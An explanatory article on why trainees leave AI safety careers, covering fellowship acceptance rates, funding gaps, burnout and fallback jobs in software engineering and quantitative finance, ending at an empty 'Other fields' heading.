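# Leaving AI safety for other careers: earning to give and later returns

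## What counts as leaving AI safety?

AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Since about 2015 it has grown from a few dozen researchers into a small profession with its own employers, funders and training programmes. Some people who train for it become software engineers, traders at quantitative finance firms or researchers in another subject. Some of them give away a large share of their pay, a practice known as earning to give, and some later return to AI safety.

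Leaving medicine or law means giving up a job in the profession, but many people who train for AI safety never hold a job in the field. They take a course, win a three-month training post or study alone for half a year, and then need an income. Any account of leaving therefore has to start with what these people are leaving and what they were trying to get into.

### The work and its employers

Technical safety work happens at AI companies, nonprofits, university groups and a few government institutes. For example, *We're hiring!* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) describes the work of Google DeepMind's safety team as aligning very capable AI systems (getting them to do what people intend), defending against systems that turn out to be misaligned once in use, and supporting coordination on safety.

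Policy work, usually called AI governance in the field, concerns the rules that companies and governments should adopt. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation with offices in London and Washington. The studies in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) include one on computing power as a lever for regulators and another on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Support work covers operations, recruiting and training newcomers ("fieldbuilding"), and grantmaking. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) cites an estimate of only 30 to 60 safety grantmakers in the world.

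Nobody keeps an official count of the AI safety workforce. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in everything else. Its largest technical employers were the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with 31. Most of the others had ten or fewer. These figures were informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Readers objected that Google DeepMind's team was bigger than the 30 listed, and one argued that, because earlier estimates had kept rising, the total was probably 50 to 100% too low. The 2025 workforce may therefore have been closer to 2,000 than 1,000, which is still a very small labour market.

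### How people train

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts training routes by how ready a person needs to be. Anyone can start immediately with free study materials, a reading group or a weekend hackathon. Structured introductory courses, such as those run by the training organisation BlueDot, have a low bar for entry. People with some background can then try a first research project under a mentor, and the most competitive fellowships are for those who are most prepared. The ranking is adequate as a rough guide, though its author admits that the placing of individual programmes is partly a matter of feel, and a commenter complained that it groups part-time unpaid schemes with full-time paid ones.

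A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term training post under an experienced mentor, usually lasting about three months. MATS, which runs large fellowships in Berkeley and London, has published more about its applicants and alumni than any other programme. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered ten weeks at $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a separate computing budget. More than 80% of its fellows get an extension of six to twelve months. AI companies also run fellowships. The one OpenAI (2026) announced in April lasts from September 2026 to February 2027. Even fellows who do well still have to find a job when their post ends.

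Career-transition grants pay people to prepare for a new career without an employer. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, supports degrees, unpaid internships and periods of independent study. Its *Career development and transition funding* lists, as one example of an eligible applicant, a software engineer who wants three months to earn certificates in information security. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000, and BlueDot has awarded 84 grants totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000.

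People without a grant or a fellowship have to fit their training around paid work. Marais (2026) describes doing this as a freelance web designer and developer in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. She redesigned pages for two safety organisations as a volunteer, took a short BlueDot course and went to conferences, while supporting herself with commercial projects. After six months of treating the paid work "like a side project", she had some promising leads but no contract.

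### Applicants and places

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* An initial screen by a language model removed fewer than a tenth of the applications. MATS then used a language model again to score the rest against fixed criteria. This stage removed the most applicants, leaving 804 who could apply to individual mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 63 of those ended up on a waiting list. Candidates for empirical research did somewhat better (107 offers to 1,683 applicants) than candidates for policy and strategy (17 to 445), although people could apply in several tracks and be counted more than once.

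The acceptance rate at MATS fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to figures in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

When so few applicants are accepted, a rejection is weak evidence about a person's ability. MATS (2026) compared applications from three earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave, and found that the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to how mentors judged participants' work. These comparisons cover only admitted applicants, so they cannot show how rejected applicants would have done, but they suggest that luck plays a large part near the cut-off.

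Other programmes are similarly oversubscribed, or more so. Kairos (2026), which runs the mentored research programme SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for a round in which it expected to take well over 500 people, up from 2,400 applications six months earlier. GovAI's three-month fellowship drew 670 applicants in 2023 and 9,700 in 2024, when it hosted 36 fellows. Pivotal, a smaller research fellowship, typically accepts around 3% of applicants.

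These ratios overstate how many people the field turns away for good, because the same person may apply to five programmes in a year and get into the fifth. Kairos also says many of the extra applications are of lower quality, though the number of good ones has risen too.

Trainees who win a place then have to compete again for jobs. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish fellowships in 2026, about as many as the field employed in 2025 on the most generous count. The forecast draws on research that Zurek had not yet published, and it may count some people more than once, because some complete several programmes. Pivotal, for example, lists Anthropic's fellowship among its alumni's destinations. Even a much lower number would be a lot of newcomers for employers of this size to hire in a year, even though they are growing.

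Employers' figures are consistent with this. One safety organisation told interviewers that it received 670 applications for one special-projects position. GovAI's *Hiring Associate*, a 2026 job advert covering staff hiring and training programmes, describes the task as finding "the top 30 candidates from 15,000 applications", which would be 500 for each place. The advert gives this as a problem for the new recruit to solve, so the numbers may be illustrative rather than a record of one hiring round.

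Few of the advertised jobs suit a beginner. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected 69 open roles from the hiring systems of eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of them, about four jobs, had a junior title or asked for two years' experience or less, while 46% had a senior title. Many of the remaining adverts didn't indicate seniority, so some may have been open to newcomers, and eight organisations are a small part of the field. But the gap between senior and junior roles is large enough that it would remain even if a good number were misclassified.

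Junior posts are scarce partly because new researchers need supervision and, as Zurek explains, there are few experienced researchers who could supervise them, a shortage that more money would not quickly fix. Organisations therefore look for people who can work alone from the start. They also need people whom the fellowships mostly do not produce. In 2025 Benjamin Todd and Conor Barnes of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of safety organisations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that chiefs of staff and people with policy experience were among the hardest to find. Several of the leaders thought one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course could be enough for jobs outside technical research. So an employer can have hundreds of applicants and still not fill a vacancy, and a capable young researcher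 can finish a fellowship and not find a job.

### Exits, returns and first entries

Here, a trainee is someone who has prepared for AI safety work through a fellowship, a course, a grant or serious self-study. An exit is a trainee's move, permanent or temporary, into paid work unrelated to AI safety. Classifying a person requires knowing what their job is, whether they still do unpaid safety work, and whether they intend to return.

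Whether someone has left AI safety depends on their job, because outsiders can usually check it and because intentions change. Unpaid work and plans to return, which outsiders usually can't check, show how far the person has moved from the field. Four invented cases of people who have finished a fellowship illustrate this.

| Case | Paid job | Unpaid safety work | Intends to return? | Exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
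| Web developer | Builds sites for retailers | None, but reads safety papers at weekends | Yes, next year | Yes |
| Trader | Trades options and donates a quarter of the salary to safety organisations | None | No | Yes |
| Postdoc | Studies protein folding at a university | Co-writes a safety paper in the evenings | Undecided | Yes |
| Unemployed applicant | None | Finishes a fellowship project | Has never stopped applying | No |

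The web developer's reading may make a return easier, but it isn't safety work because it produces nothing others can use. Marais, also a web developer, kept her existing commercial work and built things for safety organisations as well, which makes her a trainee still looking for a way in. If she had given up and gone back to commercial work alone, that would have counted as leaving.

A trader who left AI safety to earn to give may do more for the field than many people employed in it. But the donations pay for other people's direct work, meaning work on the problem itself, and the trader does none. Counting donors as still in the field would hide the choice they made and the question of whether their money is worth more than their labour would have been.

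The postdoc is the hardest to classify. Research topics overlap, and research on making machine-learning systems reliable might well count as safety work, but research on protein folding does not. Still, if a survey asked the postdoc "Do you work on AI safety?", they could honestly answer yes because of their evening work.

An unemployed person applying for safety jobs has not left the field, because they have not moved into other work, but an alumni survey would still record them as having no safety job. A programme's alumni who don't work in safety therefore can't all be counted as exits. According to MATS's figure, 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security, and the other 20% may be doing any number of things. Safety-related posts in government or security, and jobs building AI at frontier companies (the firms that develop the most capable models), also don't count as exits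 in this sense.

Leaving can be a good decision, and it need not mean that anyone failed. Someone who learns within three months that research does not suit them has lost little time. When an employer has several hundred applicants for one post, the field loses little if one of many similar candidates withdraws. It loses more when an experienced manager or policy specialist leaves, because employers struggle to find such people.

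A return is a move back into AI safety work by someone who had left it. It differs from a first entry in mid-career, when someone who has never trained for the field comes to it from another occupation. Robi Rahman's move was a first entry, though it could be mistaken for a return from earning to give. According to Coefficient Giving, which profiles him as a past grant recipient, he came from chemical engineering and turned to AI only after three years of earning to give. He then used a grant for four months of part-time study and internships, worked at the research group Epoch AI, and now works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest safety organisations.

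## Why do trainees leave?

People who have left AI safety, or given up trying to enter it, mostly say that their money ran out, nobody hired them, the jobs were in the wrong place, they decided research didn't suit them, or they burned out. These problems tend to occur together. A person who is short of money has less time to study and so does worse in the next round of applications, and months of rejections can wear out someone who had been coping well. Almost all of the evidence comes from essays, interviews and forum comments, which are much better for learning how a person came to leave than for estimating how common each cause is.

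### Money runs out

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes Richard Möhn's four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and began in April 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University, where he ran experiments on interrupting programs that learn from rewards. He spent much of that year looking for a job or internship at a safety organisation. From April 2017 he supported himself with part-time work and wrote software that he hoped would get him hired. In 2018 he applied to Ought, a research organisation, and didn't get the job, but he kept improving its code.

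The alignment researcher Paul Christiano then funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, well below what a software developer could earn, and had to use it to pay his own social insurance and save for gaps between grants. When the money ended, he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Foundation Fund, two charitable funds that supported safety research. Both rejected him, and he announced in March 2020 that he was leaving.

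Möhn explains his failure with a diagram of what an independent researcher needs. Each requirement depends on some of the others.

| Requirement | What it depends on | How it went for Möhn |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Results, and relationships with people whom funders trust | Christiano stopped paying and two funds refused |
| Time | Funding | He worked part-time until late 2018, then wasted some of the time the grant had bought |
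| Knowledge | Time to study | Months of self-study did not bring him level with people who had a master's degree or PhD |
| Results | Time, knowledge and help from other researchers | His work was not clearly good enough to earn more funding |
| Relationships | Living near other researchers, or travelling to meet them | A research camp in Toronto accepted him, but he couldn't raise the money to take part |

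The requirements form a loop that is hard to enter from outside. Someone with a PhD and a well-known supervisor can use their existing knowledge and relationships to get the first grant. Möhn had to build everything at once. He later told Linda Linsefors, who was interviewing early-career safety researchers, that more funding would have broken the loop at every point and that he would probably have carried on.

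But his account also suggests that lack of money was only the last of several problems. Two weeks after publishing it, he added that his biggest strategic mistake had been to chase results and jobs from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. In December he revised this again, saying that doing projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area instead of starting from scratch each time. The funds may have judged his work too weak, in which case the lack of money resulted from the other problems.

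More recently, a MATS alumnus quit a machine-learning job in 2024 and started a company to automate safety research. In 2025 the company raised $125,000 and spent more than half of it on computing and contractors. The founder was spending about $5,000 a month of personal savings while funders took up to six months to consider a grant application. Early in 2026, burned out and working alone, the founder decided to stop unless someone paid for the work. That April, Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience.

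The founder concluded that a small grant can be worse than none, because it lets a person continue without funding enough work to prove the idea. That may be too strong, since the grant also gave the founder a good deal of engineering experience. The founder has since taken contract work building automation tools and is still considering safety projects, so it isn't clear that they have left AI safety.

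How long a person can keep trying to enter AI safety depends on their savings. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 interview study, covered 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field or had recently succeeded. At least three were supporting families when they left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move. Three said they could afford the unpaid and badly paid work that newcomers do, but knew others who couldn't. Marais, the web designer who volunteered for two safety organisations, had heard rumours of employers exploiting people who feel they must work for free before anyone will pay them.

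### Applications fail

A software developer in Canada had much more formal preparation than Möhn but got no further. The developer had a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and about five years' experience in software. They began to worry about AI when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2023 they were exhausted by coding. They had also noticed that machine-learning researchers and policymakers often misunderstood each other, so the developer decided to become a go-between.

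The developer enrolled, with scholarships, in a master's degree in international affairs that many of the people doing interesting policy work in Canada had taken. Their thesis was on how states should prepare for AI crises. Nobody in the faculty knew enough about AI to assess it, so the supervisor insisted on finding an outside expert. The developer also sent a senior civil servant a summary of recent safety research every couple of weeks, and finished the degree with a government internship.

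After graduating in October 2025, the developer applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, including some advertised only to government staff. They also applied to every organisation with a vacancy that was affiliated with the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of AI risks. They got no interviews. By summer 2026, a year after the internship, they had fallen behind on the policy literature and no longer had the energy to continue.

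The developer then wrote a software-style postmortem, blaming a lack of hard policy experience and the mistaken assumption that an obvious need meant there would be jobs. One application form asked for the most impactful area of AI governance the candidate had worked on, and the developer had no good answer. The plan to be a go-between also required employers to believe that researchers and policymakers were talking past each other, and the developer couldn't persuade them of this without first getting an interview.

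The developer could not explain why officials and researchers kept saying that the developer sounded extremely well qualified. Most likely, it was because encouraging someone is easy, while hiring them fills one of very few posts.

Experienced professionals reported similar frustrations in *New talent is coming to AI safety*. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven interviewees said that better feedback was among the field's biggest opportunities, because candidates often could not tell whether they lacked a skill, had described themselves badly or had applied at the wrong time. Seven also came to feel that they could not keep investing in the move. Alumni of career-transition programmes said that a meaningful number of people in their cohorts had concluded that the field was closed to them and gone elsewhere. Leaders of training organisations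 had advised some people to consider other directions.

Some people who give up on applications stay in AI safety. Five of the interviewees had started their own projects, and three more were considering it. Most of the career changers in the study had responded to an earlier article by the same team, so the sample probably overrepresents people who were still interested enough to reply.

Some trainees decide beforehand how much failure they will accept. Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane with a grant to study full-time until early 2023, planned to give up if he could not get a job in the field and funders turned him down about twice. He never had to, and he spent eighteen months at the UK's AI Security Institute and now works at Arcadia Impact. Such a rule limits how much a trainee loses in a failed attempt and protects against quitting after one bad month.

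### Location and family

Möhn lived far from any centre of safety research and did not want to move, for family reasons. He knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely. The distance made each of his other problems worse, since he rarely met researchers by chance and had to pay for travel to meet them.

Others outside the main centres describe the same difficulty. One survey covered 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, 17 of them working in AI safety and 20 hoping to. They rated 15 barriers from 0 to 5, and the lack of local, well-paid jobs scored highest at 3.11, just ahead of the lack of mentors at 3.03. Policy people rated the shortage of jobs at 3.46 and technical people at 2.81, perhaps because technical work is easier to do remotely. With only 13 policy respondents, though, a few different answers could have changed the gap considerably. The survey measured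 how much each barrier hindered people, not whether it made anyone leave.

Family obligations can also rule out jobs close to home that pay too little or last only a few months. In 2026 a communications and operations professional trying to enter the field reported that one of her career mentors was leaving it because of family obligations and the need for an income. Such cases are probably under-reported, because people who leave to support a family have little reason to write about it, and this one is known only through the mentee.

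### Doubts about fit for research

Some people leave because they think they are not good enough at research, or do not enjoy it. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a 2022 essay, criticised the field for telling newcomers to stay only if they were above a certain standard. One commenter who had fallen below that standard now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning and wished they had given up sooner. They thought blunter advice would have spared them a lot of unhappiness.

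The essay disagrees, arguing that nobody can judge with much confidence after only a year how good a researcher will become. It says that people improve, and that being told they can't may itself cause burnout. Another reply supports this. Its author had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when, in 2015, a senior figure told them they were probably not clever enough for alignment research. Others encouraged them to continue, and in 2017 the senior figure admitted being wrong.

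These two stories are compatible, because an outsider is an unreliable judge of someone's ability, but people usually know whether they dislike the work. The commenter who left had tried it and was happier after leaving, which is a good reason to go even if more practice would have made them competent.

Möhn's doubts were partly about whether he enjoyed research. When he wrote software he could see whether it worked, but when he did research he was unsure that he was doing anything useful. He thought more feedback would have helped, but he lacked the time and relationships needed to get it. So a person can feel unsuited to research when the problem is that nobody is reading their work. A mentor could help them work out which it is, and Möhn said that a patient mentor in 2016 would have made a great difference.

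### Burnout

The best-known figures on burnout come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking. He discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast. About 80 people answered, though the number ranged from 60 to 110 depending on the question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The survey found that 59% had experienced burnout, 68% had trouble switching off after work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

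These figures are weak evidence of how many people leave AI safety. The respondents volunteered through an open call whose stated subject was the psychological challenges of high-impact work, which probably attracted people who had experienced them. The call also covered animal welfare, climate change and global health, and it invited people who had already stopped doing such work. The 45% includes anyone who had thought of working fewer hours. Greenberg acknowledged that burnout can mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function.

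The rates may not be unusual either. One reply to the results compared them with studies of early-career academics. In an international survey of about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Among 302 Australian PhD students, 42% often felt like impostors, while 60% of Greenberg's respondents reported feeling that way at any frequency. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results don't suggest that AI safety is much worse than academia.

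People disagree about why safety researchers burn out. Therapists who treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez that some clients live in a constant, low-level state of emergency, because any hour of rest feels like an hour taken from preventing a catastrophe. If this is the main cause, the problem is specific to this kind of work. But safety researchers may also burn out for the same reasons as postdocs, who compete for scarce permanent jobs and move from one short contract to the next. AI safety is much better funded than academia, as critics of this comparison replied, but a trainee on a three-month fellowship has even less security than a postdoc with a two-year contract. Both causes probably matter, and the second would mean that some burnout results from the shortage of jobs.

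A case from summer 2026 fits the first explanation better. A participant in the Generator Residency, a programme based at a shared office for safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, arrived with good connections and a plan to change their life to work in the field. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of the safety work they had already been doing. Another resident, who described the case, did not think long hours alone explained it. People there talked about AI safety over lunch, went home to housemates who worked on AI, and heard more about it at parties.

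Burnout can also lead people to take a break. An organiser who had helped build the field in France burned out at the start of 2025 after intense policy work. They rested for much of the year and by early 2026 were looking for a safety job at an AI company.

### Pushed out or choosing to go

These cases differ in whether the person would have stayed if offered a suitable paid post. The Canadian developer almost certainly would have, since they wrote that progress with even one application would probably have changed things. The commenter who moved to practical machine learning would not have. More jobs would keep people like the developer in the field but would not help people like the commenter, who are better off elsewhere.

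Möhn falls between them. He said that he would probably have continued with more funding, so he was largely pushed out. But he also thought he could return by working part-time while filling the gaps in his knowledge, and he didn't want to. After four years of doing what he thought he should, he preferred to do something fun. When the pandemic began, he considered spending three months improving his machine-learning skills in order to return, but decided he needed a secure income and immediately looked for a software job.

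First-person accounts are a poor guide to how people divide between these groups. Most are written by people who still care about the field, since those who lost interest rarely explain themselves on its forums. Writers also seldom know why an employer or funder rejected them. Their advice can conflict, though each may be right about their own case. Möhn regretted starting projects before he had studied enough, while another software developer, who began retraining in 2022, regretted spending too long on theory and recommended small projects from the start.

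Alumni surveys could correct for some of this, but the published results don't include reasons for leaving. MATS reported where 123 of its alumni work, what they have published and what funding they have received, but not why any of them left.

The lack of data also leaves a 2020 prediction untested. Linsefors told Möhn that many others were in his former position and that most would quit within a few years unless the field supported them better, though she called this a wild guess. The closest thing to a test is a December 2024 MATS follow-up of 18 people whose extended fellowships had ended about five months earlier. Six were doing independent research, four were taking PhDs, three had no job, and one was building skills in industry outside AI safety.

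Five months is too short to test a guess about what happens over years, and these people had the mentors and funding that Möhn lacked. A proper test would follow unsupported independent researchers, including those who never got into a fellowship. Nobody appears to have done that.

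## What do software engineering and quantitative finance offer someone who leaves?

Möhn started looking for a software job in spring 2020, shortly before hiring surged. A trainee who leaves AI safety in late 2026 faces a harder market. Software companies have cut back on hiring beginners. Trading firms pay far more but have never hired many people. Experienced engineers still have a reasonable fallback, but people who went straight from university into safety training can't count on finding a job in either industry.

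### Software engineering

The most detailed evidence on junior hiring comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It includes only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that companies joining or leaving ADP don't distort the trend. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, and software development is in the most exposed group.

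Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

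The fall for software developers is about as large. *Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of conference slides by the same economists from January 2026, reported that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped 20% since late 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the figures monthly. Its October 2026 update still showed large declines for that age group, along with modest declines for the next-youngest developers and growth among older ones.

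Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave or lose their jobs. This hurts trainees finishing a fellowship more than peers who stayed in junior programming jobs, because the trainees have to find a new job.

It is less certain that AI caused the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations but shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys. Other researchers disagree about the cause, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes. A Danish study found the same age pattern, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether those firms encouraged AI use. Another study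 attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

A trainee who needs a job this year faces the same shortage of junior jobs whatever its cause, but the cause affects whether the shortage will last. If AI tools are replacing junior work, better tools will probably make it worse. If companies are avoiding juniors because it is hard to supervise them remotely, a return to offices could bring some of the jobs back.

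Vacancies have recovered somewhat, mainly for experienced people. US listings for software developers rose by about 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026), uses figures from the job site Indeed to date the rise from February 2025, and adds that listings were still about 27.5% below pre-pandemic levels. The recovery may have ended by November. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) found that demand for engineers had stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and job changes among 124 million professionals.

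Rachitsky also found that remote work was at a record low and that technology jobs were concentrating in the San Francisco Bay Area. This is bad news for people who left AI safety because they couldn't move, since the best software jobs are increasingly in the same place as many safety jobs.

New graduates are struggling to find work. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates was about 7.1%, partly because so many students chose the subject during the boom. Universities say most graduates eventually get jobs, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI. One graduate sent out hundreds of applications and got almost no response. At an engineering conference, he then described a group project on an AI-powered search tool, and a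 civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI to its staff. A year later he moved to an AI start-up.

The shift to senior staff has been sharp at Anthropic, which uses AI heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior posts make up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires. The share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. The company tripled in size over the past year and its technical workforce kept growing, so the number of juniors hired may not have fallen as much as their share. But in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

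Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Few companies have changed their hiring as much. But Anthropic is one of the largest employers of safety researchers, so inexperienced trainees can be at the same disadvantage there whether they apply for safety work or ordinary engineering.

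Pay has held up better than hiring. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports that the adjustment has been mainly in the number of jobs and not in base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. The median US developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, according to government statistics. Beginners earn less than that, but many would earn more than a MATS fellow, whose stipend is equivalent to $60,000 a year, not counting housing and meals.

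Someone who leaves AI safety because of burnout may not find software work restful. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of technology workers in which 55.7% were at least moderately burned out, up from 44.7% a year earlier. While 82% said AI made them better at their jobs, 51% worried about having to do more for the same pay. Burnout was less common at companies with ten or fewer people, at 42%. The survey came from a careers and product newsletter whose readers may not be typical, but that matters less for the change between the two years.

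So a trainee can no longer count on a programming job as a fallback. Someone with several years of experience, such as the Canadian developer who spent years preparing for policy work, probably still can. A 23-year-old who went from a degree to a fellowship has a much weaker fallback. The payroll data record age, not experience, so they don't show how employers treat a 30-year-old with a PhD who has never worked as a developer. Such a person may well have to compete for the same junior posts.

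### Quantitative finance

Quantitative finance firms use mathematical models to trade shares, options and other assets. Some, such as Jane Street and Optiver, trade mainly with their own money, while hedge funds such as Two Sigma invest clients' money.

Many traders work in market making, which means offering to buy and sell the same asset at slightly different prices. A firm that buys a share at $99.95 and sells it at $100.05 makes ten cents, but it loses 95 cents if the price falls to $99 before it can sell. Computers now carry out most of these trades, so traders spend much of their time adjusting the models that guide them, limiting the firm's losses and deciding what to do when prices move unusually.

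Quantitative finance researchers look for patterns in data that predict price changes. A researcher might suspect that one company's results affect its suppliers' share prices a day later. They would measure the effect in old data, check for it in data they had not yet looked at, and subtract the cost of trading on it. Usually little or no profit remains. The work resembles empirical safety research, since both involve running many experiments and trying not to mistake chance results for real effects.

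Candidates for trading jobs usually take timed tests of arithmetic and logic, followed by interviews about probability. In a typical question, a player rolls a die and can either take that number of dollars or roll again and take the second result instead. A single roll is worth $3.50 on average, so the player should keep a 4, 5 or 6 and roll again otherwise. Half the time the player keeps an average of $5, and half the time they get a new roll worth $3.50, so the game is worth $4.25. The interviewer may then ask how much the candidate would pay to play, and change the rules while the candidate is answering.

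Researchers face harder questions on statistics and programming, and many have PhDs. Applicants rarely need to know finance. But firms fill many of their graduate posts from their own summer internships, which are mostly for students. Someone who finished university three years ago and then trained for AI safety has missed the usual entry route and may have to compete with experienced applicants.

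In 2024 and 2025, the best-paying firms advertised base salaries of roughly $200,000 to $300,000 for new graduates in the US, and bonuses could bring first-year pay above $400,000. Smaller firms generally pay less. After the first year, pay depends heavily on how much money the trader and the firm make. Such high pay attracts some people who want to donate much of what they earn.

Very few applicants get these jobs. Even the largest firms take only a few hundred interns and graduates a year, and Citadel, one of the biggest, has accepted fewer than one in a hundred applicants for its recent internships. MATS accepts a much larger share, though the comparison is rough because it attracts different people and many candidates apply to several trading firms. Still, a trainee who couldn't get a fellowship can't count on getting a trading job, although some will do better at trading interviews,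 which test different abilities.

### Bonuses, notice and non-competes

Trading firms usually pay bonuses once a year, often in the first few months, and only to people who still work there. A trader with a $250,000 salary who expects a $200,000 bonus in February could lose the whole bonus by resigning in November to join a safety organisation, so most people in that position would wait three months. Many firms also hold back part of each bonus for two or three years and may keep it if the employee leaves, so someone with several years of deferred pay outstanding could lose money whenever they resign.

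A trader's contract can also include a non-compete clause, which bars them from joining a competitor for a fixed period after they leave, commonly six months to two years. Firms often keep paying the base salary during that time. US regulators tried to ban most non-competes, but a court blocked the rule in 2024 and the regulators stopped defending it in 2025. State law therefore still decides most cases, and California enforces almost no non-competes.

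A non-compete would rarely stop someone from joining a safety organisation, because a nonprofit that evaluates AI models doesn't compete with a trading firm. An AI company that sells forecasting tools to investors might be less clear, so the wording of the clause matters. Some traders could begin safety work while their old firm was still paying them not to trade elsewhere, if the contract allowed other employment.

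Notice periods are more likely to cause a delay. Some firms put departing staff on garden leave, which means they stay at home on full pay but are still employees and usually can't start another job. This can last several months, especially in Britain. A safety organisation that needs someone immediately may hire another candidate, but an organisation willing to wait would lose only a few months.

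Software engineers can usually leave more easily than traders. In the US, two weeks' notice is customary. Large technology companies often pay partly in shares that employees receive over about four years, which gives people a reason to stay. Early in a career, though, the shares they would forfeit by leaving are generally worth less than a trader's bonus.

### How employers value safety training

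Some people who advise trainees argue that technical study for AI safety carries little risk, because companies want machine-learning skills anyway, and that studying policy, strategy or fieldbuilding is less useful outside the field. The argument is plausible but largely untested. There seems to be no published survey of how software companies or trading firms view a safety fellowship.

The closest evidence comes from a 2024 MATS survey of 72 alumni. MATS asked those who had got past the first round of a hiring process how the fellowship had helped them. Of these, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials or achievements that employers could recognise. The published results don't separate safety employers from others, and safety organisations are much more likely to know what MATS is.

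A few alumni thought they had got less engineering practice because of the fellowship. A former machine-learning engineer said they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, which involved harder technical problems than the faster, higher-level work at MATS. Another said that without the fellowship they would probably have spent more time learning to code, but would later have spent some of their programming time on theory instead, so the total would have been about the same. Both were asked specifically about negative effects, and many other alumni reported none.

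These alumni attended MATS between 2021 and 2023, before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies. The practice they missed may matter less now, at least the practice in writing routine code. The former engineer's complaint remains more relevant, because difficult engineering problems build the judgement that employers want from senior staff. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over specialist knowledge and implementation. A fellow who has chosen a research question, run the experiments and finished a paper can offer some evidence of autonomy and judgement.

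Changes to job interviews may also help people who leave AI safety. *A proposal* (2026), an essay on hiring junior engineers, reports that the design company Canva has replaced its computer science fundamentals interview with one that requires candidates to use AI. One engineering manager at Anthropic has stopped giving coding interviews. Such changes favour people who have spent months running experiments with language models over people who have memorised standard programming exercises. The essay goes too far in saying that the market has no use for what recent students learned, since somebody still has to notice when the AI's code is wrong.

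Trading firms are less likely to give credit for a fellowship at the first stage, where a timed arithmetic test matters more than a publication. A good machine-learning paper could help someone applying for a research post, though. Policy training helps least in either industry. The Canadian developer's master's degree would add little to an application to a software company, where their earlier programming experience would matter much more.

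### Other fields

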